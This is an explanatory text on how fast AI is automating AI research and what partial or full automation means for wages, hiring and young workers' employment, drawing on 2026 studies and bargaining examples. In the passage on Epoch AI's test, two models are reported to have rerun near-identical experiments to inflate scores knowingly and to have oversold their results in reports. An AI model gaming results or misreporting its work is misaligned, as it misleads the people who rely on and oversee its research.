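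According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the horizon of leading models was about 30 seconds in 2022, four minutes in 2023 and 40 minutes in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

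A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that it can replace three days of an employee's work. The failures are manageable where a test exposes them at once, but they add a lot of work where somebody must look for them. The horizon estimates are also uncertain. In March 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, for which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The trend is more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

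Doubling the length of tasks AI can do is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent doublings more impressive than some of the early ones.

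Real work seems to be harder for AI than the test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with data that OpenAI and Google released on AI use inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation.

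METR's newer tests suggest that AI is weaker at tasks whose results are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, and such training is harder when success is vague or slow to appear.

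In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. Anthropic also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The research estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it deserves more caution than the coding figure.

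An AI that writes 90 per cent of an engineer's code is doing much less than 90 per cent of her job. If AI wrote all of the invented engineer's code and needed no supervision, she would save 14 of her 40 hours, and her output would rise by only about half. METR studied the overall effect at Anthropic and concluded, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

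A doubling is a very large effect for a research organisation, but it is far from research without researchers. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI directly tested whether AI could do research by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared their work with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to run the whole project by itself, from the first idea to the write-up.

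GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at best 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and it seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Both also wrote reports that oversold the results. A person therefore had to check everything, which used up some of the time the models were supposed to save.

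The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human technique. They still did not match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. This is only one task, and Owen and Bye stress that models do far better on it than they would have a year earlier.

Other tests in 2026 found a similar division of labour. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which AI agents took on the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

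In all of these cases, AI took over producing the work sooner than choosing what to do and judging the results. A worker at an AI company would want to know how quickly AI is taking over those choices and judgments. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5, partly so that researchers can track the ratings over time. An engineer can rate and track her five tasks in the same way. If AI suddenly became able to remove 60 per cent of the time she spends settling requirements, she would lose another four hours of necessary work, and the company's need for her would fall by much more than the four hours suggest.

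## Judging whether partial automation raises or lowers pay

If AI does the work that used to fill half of an engineer's hours, her pay can rise or fall. In the wage formula, AI can raise both v, the value she brings in, and f, the employer's fallback. If her outside option stays the same, her pay rises only if AI adds more to v than to f.

The insurance analyst earned 128 before her company had any AI, and 92 once a system could bring in 90 without her. The second figure assumed the system didn't improve her own work. Suppose she uses it too, and together they bring in 260. The surplus is then 260 − 90 − 80 = 90, her 40 per cent share is 36, and her wage is 116. She brings in 30 per cent more than she did before the system arrived but earns 9 per cent less. If they bring in 300 together, her wage is 132, slightly more than the original 128. She breaks even at 290, where v has risen by 90,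 as much as f.

Even at 300, she gets only 4 of the extra 100. What the company keeps after paying her goes from 72 to 168.

Workers usually notice v going up, because they get through more cases. The rise in f is harder to notice, partly because the fallback may be a novice using the system rather than the system working alone. If a novice paid 50 could bring in 140 with the system's help, the company's fallback would also be 90. How well the least experienced colleagues do with a new tool is therefore a useful sign of whether f is rising.

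The system can also raise v and f at different times. Suppose its first version raises v to 260 but f only to 30, so the analyst's wage rises to 140. A later version then raises f to 90 but leaves v unchanged, and her wage falls to 116. An early raise is therefore weak evidence about where her pay will end up.

### Simple tasks and expert tasks

The fallback depends a lot on how many other people could do what is left of the job. Autor and Thompson base their theory of automation and pay on this, ranking tasks by the expertise each one needs. In their theory, a worker can do only tasks at or below her own level of expertise, and she must be able to do every task in her job that isn't automated. So only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter the occupation.

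A job might have tasks at skill levels 2, 5 and 8. If software takes over the level 2 task, the worker spends more time on the harder ones and produces more, and nobody new qualifies for the job, so her pay tends to rise. If software takes over the level 8 task instead, anyone at level 5 can do the job. Newcomers may well earn more than before, but their arrival pushes down existing workers' pay.

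In the formal model, machines learn tasks in order of difficulty. Pay in a skilled occupation rises with each advance until a machine can do the occupation's last expert task, then drops straight to the pay of jobs that anyone can do.

Autor and Thompson's main example is American accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did a lot of routine work that computers took over. They explain that accounting software removed filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with complex reconciliations and problem-solving. Inventory software and handheld scanners removed the harder part of an inventory clerk's job, the tracking and pricing calculations, and left mainly counting and stocking.

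| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Pay rose by 39 per cent for accounting clerks and fell by 13 per cent for inventory clerks. Total earnings, estimated roughly by multiplying jobs by hourly pay, were about 5 per cent lower in 2018 than in 1980 for accounting clerks and more than twice as high for inventory clerks. A clerk who is confident of keeping her job and a union that represents the whole occupation could therefore reasonably disagree about the same software.

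The pattern holds well beyond clerks. Autor and Thompson compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations, and rated tasks as more expert when their descriptions used rarer, more specialised words. When an occupation's required expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay rose by nearly 2 per cent and its employment fell by about 5 per cent, relative to other occupations. Losing tasks by itself did not reliably lower pay.

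To get closer to cause and effect, researchers calculated how the expertise required in each occupation would change if the occupation lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The calculated changes predicted later changes in pay, which makes it less likely that something else caused both tasks and pay to change.

These are averages for occupations, though, and Autor and Thompson could not separate changes in what existing workers earned from changes in who did the work. If the worst-paid accounting clerks left, the average would rise without anyone getting a raise. The job losses were also slow, at about 1 per cent a year, so retirement could have absorbed many of them. Workers may not have 38 years to adjust to AI. Employment also collapsed in a few occupations, including telephone operators. That does not fit a model where every job keeps some tasks that only people can do.

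The same task can be simple in one job and expert in another. Autor and Thompson point out that basic coding may be a minor task for a senior software engineer but the main skill of a junior one. AI left the hypothetical engineer with 19.6 hours of work a week, including 11.2 hours of settling requirements and answering for failures. AI has removed the simpler part of her job if her company would trust only an experienced engineer with that work, but the expert part if an account manager with a coding tool could do it. She could test this by writing a job advertisement for the remaining work and asking who would be qualified.

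Automation's effect on pay can change as it continues. Inventory systems reduced the expertise needed for warehouse work and opened it to more people. Amazon is now trying to replace many of those jobs with robots, and Autor and Thompson expect that the remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer.

### The last tenth of a job

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent, which will grow to fill the working day as people become far more productive. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans examines when that would happen and when the employer would instead need fewer people.

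Partial automation can raise pay when a job's tasks depend on one another, so that poor work on one spoils the rest. Automating one task gives the worker more time for the others, and if those tasks benefit from more attention, the whole result improves. Gans and Avi Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. For instance, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can take more care over strategy.

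Suppose, as an invented example, that the analyst's job has two essential tasks, and its value v is 800 multiplied by the quality of each. She splits her time and does both at a quality of 0.5, so v is 800 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 200. A machine then takes over one task and does it no better than she did, also at 0.5. With all her time on the other task, she reaches 0.75, and v rises by half, to 800 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 300.

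The machine cannot do the second task at all, so alone it produces nothing of value and the company's fallback is still zero. Her wage rises from 128 to 168. If the machine then learns to do the second task poorly, at a quality of 0.225, it could bring in 90 alone, and her wage falls to 132. Once its quality on that task passes 0.55, the fallback exceeds 220 and the job ends, even though she is still clearly better at the task than the machine.

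The last tenth of a job left to the worker can be very well paid while it is a true bottleneck, and progress in automating that part is the greatest threat to the worker. Gans warns that automation may advance in jumps, because automating one task changes how much an employer gains from automating the next. Firms may therefore buy several tools together.

Employers can also redesign the job. Gans gives the example of a radiologist who reads scans and consults with other doctors. If AI reads the scans, the hospital could combine consulting and supervising the AI in one broad role, or split them between specialists. The new job may depend on a skill that hardly mattered before and may no longer require the one that supported the old salary. Someone negotiating over such a change needs to see the new job description before agreeing to a pay grade.

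Pay can stay the same while the job gets harder. If routine cases used to give a support worker a rest between difficult ones, a day of only difficult cases may be worse even at a slightly higher wage. Gans notes that payroll records would not show this, nor any unrecorded hours that people work because of deadlines or managers, or because they enjoy the task.

### Whether cheaper work brings in more customers

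Automation usually lowers the cost of a service, and a lower price attracts customers. The *price elasticity of demand*, e, measures how strongly they respond. A 1 per cent price cut raises the quantity sold by about 0.5 per cent if e is 0.5, and by about 1.5 per cent if e is 1.5.

Suppose AI halves the labour needed for each unit of a service, and the price halves too. Customers buy 2^e times as much, and each unit takes half the labour, so employment changes by a factor of

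2^e × ½ = 2^(e − 1)

At an elasticity of 0.5, employment falls by 29 per cent, while at 1.5 it rises by 41 per cent. At exactly 1, employment stays the same because the extra sales require as much labour as automation saves.

This is a useful first calculation, but it assumes that labour is the only cost, that the AI is free and that competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers. It also assumes that the elasticity stays constant over a very large price cut and that quality, wages and working hours don't change.

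The assumption about costs matters most. If labour makes up only 40 per cent of the price, and rent, equipment and other costs make up the rest, halving the labour cuts the price by only 20 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise by about 40 per cent and employment falls by 30 per cent. The elasticity would have to be above 3.1 for employment to grow. If the employer keeps its old price, employment halves whatever the elasticity, unless a better service draws in new customers.

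A single firm can face much more elastic demand than its industry does, because it can take customers from its rivals. The first accountancy firm to use new software to cut its prices may therefore hire while the profession shrinks, but it loses that advantage once its rivals have the same software. A union has reason to doubt an employer's growth forecast if it depends on winning business from competitors who are buying the same tools.

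Higher demand for the service also does not guarantee higher pay. Employers have to bid for workers when few people can do the remaining work, but if almost anyone can do it, they can hire more people at the same wage. Something similar happened to inventory clerks, who became more numerous and worse paid.

Autor and Thompson assume elastic demand in their formal model, which rules out the case where higher productivity leaves an occupation with too little work. They accept that this could also explain the fall in accounting clerks' jobs, since companies may not have wanted much more bookkeeping as it got cheaper. But weak demand would not easily explain why the clerks' pay rose, unless the lower-paid jobs disappeared first.

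### If AI could do every task

Partial automation can raise pay because some valuable tasks still need a person. Economists disagree about what happens as those tasks run out. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages rise in the early stages of automation and fall in the later ones, when the loss of work outweighs the gain in productivity. If tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. If there is no maximum and enough very hard tasks remain, wages can rise forever.

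The effect on wages also depends on how easily one task can replace another. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), when tasks are poor substitutes, better machines make workers more productive but also crowd them into fewer tasks. In the long run, these two effects cancel out and wages stop growing. When tasks are good substitutes, automation never takes over every task, and wages keep rising.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from full automation. Restrepo assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and assumes that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and proves that AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. AI may leave some other work entirely to people,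 possibly including hospitality or live performance.

Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, boils the result down to a change in one formula. With a single type of worker, it looks like this:

Before: Y = Q^(1 − α) × L^α

After: Y = A × (Q + κL)

Before full automation, a worker's marginal product is αY/L, where Y is output, L is labour and α is labour's constant share of output. It therefore grows whenever the economy does. After full automation, it is Aκ, where κ is the computing power needed to replace one worker and A is what a unit of computing power produces. If it takes 10 units to replace an hour of someone's work and each unit produces $3, the wage is $30 an hour. The wage stays at $30 however rich the economy becomes, so labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

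Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be no lower than in a world without AI. If a representative 1 per cent of workers moved to an island and worked there without AI, they could produce as much as they did before AI. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which cannot happen in an efficient market. So their wages in the AI economy must be at least as high.

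The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, because the islanders would also need land and energy. It also compares against an economy without AI, but today's workers already live in one with some AI. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, argue that a gain from today's partial automation is much less certain. They also doubt that computing power will keep growing as it has, since the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent around the turn of the century to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Slower growth would delay full automation and keep people useful for longer.

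Land and energy are central to the pessimistic case. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, treats AI that can do all human work, including physical work, as a huge increase in the number of workers. Suppose output depends on labour, capital and land with exponents of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (invented figures). If AI multiplies the workforce by 1,000 and capital stays fixed, the wage falls by 94 per cent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage still falls by half, because the amount of land hasn't changed.

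Better technology could make up for this. In the example, doubling productivity would restore the original wage. Barnett's argument therefore also depends on innovation eventually slowing down, which he argues physical limits ensure. When it does, wages fall towards the cost of keeping the cheapest worker running. For an AI, that cost is mostly energy and may be lower than the cost of feeding a person.

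In January 2025 Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The argument from physical limits is much stronger for the distant future than for the next 20 years. For wages to crash within 20 years, AI would probably have to multiply far faster than factories, roads and new technology, and Barnett thinks wages could plausibly rise in that time instead. The forecast is only about wages, and people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

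A common reply to such forecasts is *comparative advantage*, the principle that everyone gains when each party does the work for which it gives up the least, even if one party is better at everything. Noah Smith gives an example in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. The same computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Using the computing power for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for a $1,000 appointment, so the doctor keeps the appointment even though AI is five times better at it.

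That gives the doctor work, but her pay depends on how scarce computing power is. Suppose five of her appointments do as much good as one of AI's. If computing power becomes so plentiful that an AI appointment costs $500, nobody will pay her more than $100, a fifth of that, for one of hers. If an AI appointment costs $50, she gets at most $10. Barnett objects more generally that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food.

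Smith answers that computing power will never become worthless, because a richer society will find more uses for it. Restrepo's model supports this, since both wages and the price of computing power settle above zero. But the model does not support the idea that only people would do some essential work. A large enough trading partner produces both goods and sets their prices, and AI would be large enough to do this.

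The Noahpinion argument also works only if AI is limited by a resource that people do not need themselves. Computing power is such a resource, but energy and land are not. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things when cars arrived, but they lost out because people had better uses for the land and care that horses needed. Smith therefore favours rules to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

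The disagreement about wages depends mostly on what stays scarce. Restrepo's argument that wages do not fall requires that nothing important is scarce except computing power and skill. If land is also scarce, the same proof shows only that wages and land rents together do not fall, so people who rent could still be worse off. Barnett's opposing argument requires land or energy to run short faster than technology can compensate. Anyone who expects labour to keep a large share of income has to reject the premise that AI can do everything. Autor describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which some essential tasks always need people, and labour's share of income rises towards 100 per cent.

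For workers today, how pay changes during the transition to automation may matter more than where it ends up. Restrepo finds that if a shortage of computing power limits automation, each skill's pay changes gradually as workers move from one task to the next. If the obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to automate a task, pay can suddenly rise or fall when someone discovers how. A specialist's salary may be highest just before someone discovers how to automate the last task that requires their skill. That discovery always lowers the skill's pay, because employers had been paying extra for work that only people with the skill could do.

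## Reading the evidence on whether skilled workers are being displaced

In theory, automation could raise or lower the pay for a particular job, so it helps to know what has happened to similar workers so far. By mid-2026, experienced people in occupations with high AI exposure had mostly kept their jobs and their pay. Young people trying to enter the same occupations had fallen behind, and economists disagree about how much AI contributed to this. The figures are easy to misread because news reports often describe slower growth as a loss, or an unfilled vacancy as a dismissal.

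### What a 19 per cent gap means

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a payroll processor for firms with more than 26 million American employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracked a fixed set of those firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by the 2023 exposure scores and measured how employment in each had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

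Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of mass job loss. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The study's headline figure is that employment of these young workers in the more exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. A year earlier, this gap was 15 per cent.

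This 19 per cent is a relative fall, and very different histories could produce it:

| November 2022 = 100 | Exposed occupations | Other occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to workers aged 22 to 25 | 89 | 110 | 19% |
| Invented case: both grow | 105 | 130 | 19% |
| Invented case: only the exposed shrink | 81 | 100 | 19% |

A relative measure is useful because it removes the effect of anything that affects all young workers equally, such as a recession. But it can also count one person twice. Suppose ten young people who would have become programmers become electricians instead. Employment falls from 100 to 90 in one set of occupations and rises from 100 to 110 in the other. Employment in the first set is now 18 per cent lower than in the second, although total employment has not changed.

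Something like this may have happened. The exposed occupations employed about 57 per cent of 22- to 25-year-olds in 2022, but growth in other occupations made up for most of the jobs lost there, so the age group's total employment fell by only 1.9 per cent. That is still a poor result, since employment grew in every older age group. The exposed occupations also cut their employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in absolute terms. ADP Research reports that it was 4.3 per cent lower in June 2026 than a year before, the 33rd month in a row with a year-on-year fall.

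Movement into other occupations would also help to explain a result that seems to contradict the payroll study. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate to look for a rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25. They focused on June to August, when this group's rate is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Unemployment in summer 2026 did not jump compared with previous summers, and recent graduates' position did not worsen relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

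A computer science graduate counts as employed whether she writes software or waits tables, so the unemployment rate can stay flat even if software employers stop hiring. The survey also covers few people in any narrow group, so it could miss a modest rise. Even so, the result counts against some prominent predictions, such as the fear of Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, that 2026 graduates would face the highest unemployment in years.

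How bad 2026 looks for graduates also depends on which year it is compared with. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's review *What is really happening to jobs?* puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Graduates could therefore have had a hard time in 2026 even if that summer was not much worse than the previous ones.

### Fewer hires, few dismissals

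Payroll records show who joins a firm and who leaves it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and departures had slowed since 2022 at every age. Among young workers, the departure rate fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those barely exposed. A wave of dismissals would have raised it. The gap in young workers' employment between these occupations came from differences in hiring.

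A firm can greatly shrink a group of workers without dismissing anyone. Suppose an accountancy firm hires five graduates a year and each is a junior for four years, so it has 20 juniors. If it starts hiring four a year instead, it will have 16 juniors four years later, a fall of 20 per cent, even if all the existing juniors are promoted on time.

European studies find a similar pattern. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Contract terminations have also fallen, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from employment at other firms. In Germany, *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports falling employment among career starters in highly exposed occupations but stable employment overall. Similar results in three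 countries make it less likely that the American pattern is specific to ADP's customers. They are weaker evidence that AI is the cause, because all three countries also went through a pandemic and sharp rises in interest rates.

Employers have reasons to stop hiring juniors while keeping experienced staff. Dismissing an established employee may require a redundancy payment and lead to a dispute, and the firm loses what that person knows about its customers and systems. Leaving a vacancy open requires no redundancy payment and usually avoids a dispute.

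AI may also be better at the kind of work juniors do. Graduates arrive mainly with *codified knowledge*, which can be written down and taught. Experienced workers also have *tacit knowledge*, which is unwritten and picked up through practice. A chatbot trained on textbooks has much of the codified knowledge but lacks tacit knowledge such as how to handle a firm's most difficult client. In the wage formula, it therefore raises the employer's fallback more for a junior post than for a senior one. It may also make a senior worker more valuable, since someone has to judge its output.

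Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some support for this in Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. In some occupations people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, while in others they mostly work through tasks with it. Young workers' employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing over whole tasks. This link weakened steadily with age. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster where people used AI collaboratively.

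Experience seems to protect workers less in jobs that do not usually require a degree. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers are graduates, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs also appears among workers up to age 30. The overall figures are therefore less reassuring for an experienced customer service agent than for an experienced lawyer.

Because employers seem to adjust through hiring first, a worker can look for early signs in her own department. If three people have left in the past year and the company has replaced none of them, while the workload has stayed the same or grown, the employer probably has a better fallback than before if she leaves. She could notice this well before any redundancy notice, though a hiring freeze caused by lack of money would look much the same to her.

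### Whether AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and say they have not estimated AI's causal effect. Differences in education make that effect hard to isolate, because occupations more exposed to AI employ far more graduates. In the least exposed fifth, graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of the workforce in any occupation. Young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts that gap to about 9 points and makes the estimate much less certain.

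The choice between 18 and 9 depends on why graduate jobs did badly, which the payroll data cannot show. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and 18 is the better figure. If graduates suffered for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 is better.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI. Employment in exposed occupations boomed relative to others during the pandemic, then began a relative decline before ChatGPT was released. Young workers' relative employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in mid-2020. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took it below its pre-boom level. If the decline were only a return to normal, it should have ended in late 2022, but it continued for more than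 three years after that.

Rising interest rates could explain part of the early decline. The Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and SIEPR cites two papers that date the fall in hiring to the months in between. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate barely changed. But they acknowledge that their measure comes mostly from goods-producing industries and may miss the effect on office work.

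Remote work is harder to dismiss as an alternative explanation. It can make juniors less worth hiring, because they learn more slowly when they rarely sit near experienced colleagues. Accounting for remote work lowers the payroll estimate only from 18 points to 15. But Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much of the apparent link with AI. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

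The biggest concern with using the ADP data for a national estimate is probably that they disagree with official surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP sample but about 2 in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The ADP firms are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace most of the discrepancy to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The direction of the American result therefore looks more reliable than its size.

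### Following the firms that adopted AI

Exposure scores show what AI could do in an occupation, but not whether a given employer uses it. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) identified firms that do use it. Statistics Denmark kept asking firms about AI in 2022, when the EU's statistical office dropped the question, so the economists could tell which firms first used it in 2023. They matched these firms to monthly records of every wage payment in the country.

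The adopters were larger than other firms and had more educated staff, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. Bonin and colleagues instead projected each firm's employment from its own 2021–2022 trend and measured how far actual employment later differed from that projection. Relative to non-adopters, employment at adopters was about 6 per cent below the projection after two years and about 11 per cent below by late 2025. The shortfall came from reduced hiring, and wages did not respond. In exposed occupations, employment at adopters was 25 per cent below trend, compared with 7 per cent in their other occupations.

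A firm can fall below its growth path and still grow. A firm with 50 staff that was growing by 5 per cent a year would have about 58 after three years. If it is 11 per cent below that, it has between 51 and 52, slightly more than it started with. It could therefore employ about six fewer people than expected without anyone having lost a job.

The whole effect came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which ended up about 15 per cent below trend. Larger adopters stayed on trend overall but moved employment out of exposed occupations and into others. Bonin and colleagues offer no certain explanation for this difference. Large firms may have more other work to offer, so a union there would be more realistic in demanding internal transfers than one at a small firm.

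Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall, because firms chose whether to adopt it. An owner who has already decided to stop hiring has a good reason to buy software that helps the existing staff cope. Expanding firms can also adopt AI. SIEPR cites a study by Ramp, which sells expense-management software, in which firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10 per cent over the next two years. Ramp's customers lean towards technology companies, and growing companies buy more of most products, so some of these firms may have adopted AI because they were already growing.

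The two results point in opposite directions, so neither can be taken at face value as AI's effect. The Danish result deserves more weight because it uses an official survey and compares each firm with its own past. It is also more recent than Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, which found no effect of chatbots on earnings but ended in December 2024. Even so, Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the extra decline in exposed industries to AI adoption, and they find almost no effect on total Danish employment.

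### What has happened to pay

Pay has changed much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay changed by similar amounts in more and less exposed occupations and across age groups. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, as the bargaining formula would predict if the employer's fallback had improved a little. Their records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which make up much of the pay in many exposed jobs and are easier to cut than a salary.

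Stable pay could mean that AI raised the value of some tasks and lowered that of others by similar amounts, or that salaries are slow to adjust. The second possibility matters to a negotiator because an employer that has not yet cut pay may still have gained the power to do so.

Average pay can also hide a change in what employers are paying for. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses American earnings data from 2018 to June 2026 to estimate how much extra pay goes with another year of schooling or experience. It compares the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed quarter, before and after ChatGPT's release.

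Before the release, workers in the exposed occupations earned about 7.5 log points more with each extra year of schooling. (A log point is close to 1 per cent when changes are small.) Afterwards, this premium fell by 0.55 log points relative to the other occupations. For someone with four extra years of education, this would reduce the pay advantage from about 35 per cent to about 32 per cent.

The pay gain from one more year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people with three years' experience, did not change significantly at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 log points at twenty-five. The last figure is a fall in the value of adding one more year at that stage, not a cut in older workers' pay. The yearly changes add up over a career, so if they follow a straight line through these estimates, someone with 25 years' experience is still about 2 per cent further ahead of a complete beginner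 than before.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues interpret this as a change in what employers pay for different kinds of knowledge. In their view, AI supplies codified knowledge cheaply, so schooling adds less to pay, while practical judgement becomes more valuable early in a career. Some of what people learned decades ago loses value because it concerns older ways of working. The timing supports this interpretation, because the changes begin with ChatGPT's release and do not appear when the same test uses the start of the pandemic. But earnings can be measured only for people with jobs, so if employers have become choosier about which juniors to hire, that alone could change how pay varies with schooling and experience.

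### Where later experts come from

A firm that hires fewer juniors now will have fewer people to promote in ten years. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, identifies another problem, which can arise even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In Ide's model, beginners learn tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and later become about as good as that expert, so their future skill depends on which experts train them.

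In an invented example, a leading tax adviser trains four juniors, while a mediocre one cannot find any at a wage worth paying. Software then takes over half of the routine work that juniors do, so the leading adviser needs only two, and the other two go to work for the mediocre one. All four still have jobs, and total output rises because both advisers are now producing. But the next generation has two people trained by the leading adviser instead of four, and those two will train fewer excellent successors in turn.

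The two displaced juniors would gladly pay to stay with the leading adviser, since learning from her would raise their earnings for decades. But they have no savings, their wage cannot go below zero, and no bank will lend against a skill it cannot repossess. They used to do routine work in exchange for training, but the software has made that work less valuable.

The effect reverses if AI reduces the supervision each case needs so much that the leading adviser can run many more cases and take on more juniors than before. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but admits that hardly any data yet track where displaced juniors end up. *Learning by Doing* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, reports estimates from an early version of Ide's paper. In these estimates, automating 5 per cent of entry-level tasks lowers long-run American growth by 0.05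 percentage points a year, and automating 30 per cent lowers it by more than 0.3 points. Such numbers depend heavily on the model, and AEI is sceptical about projecting AI's effects so far ahead.

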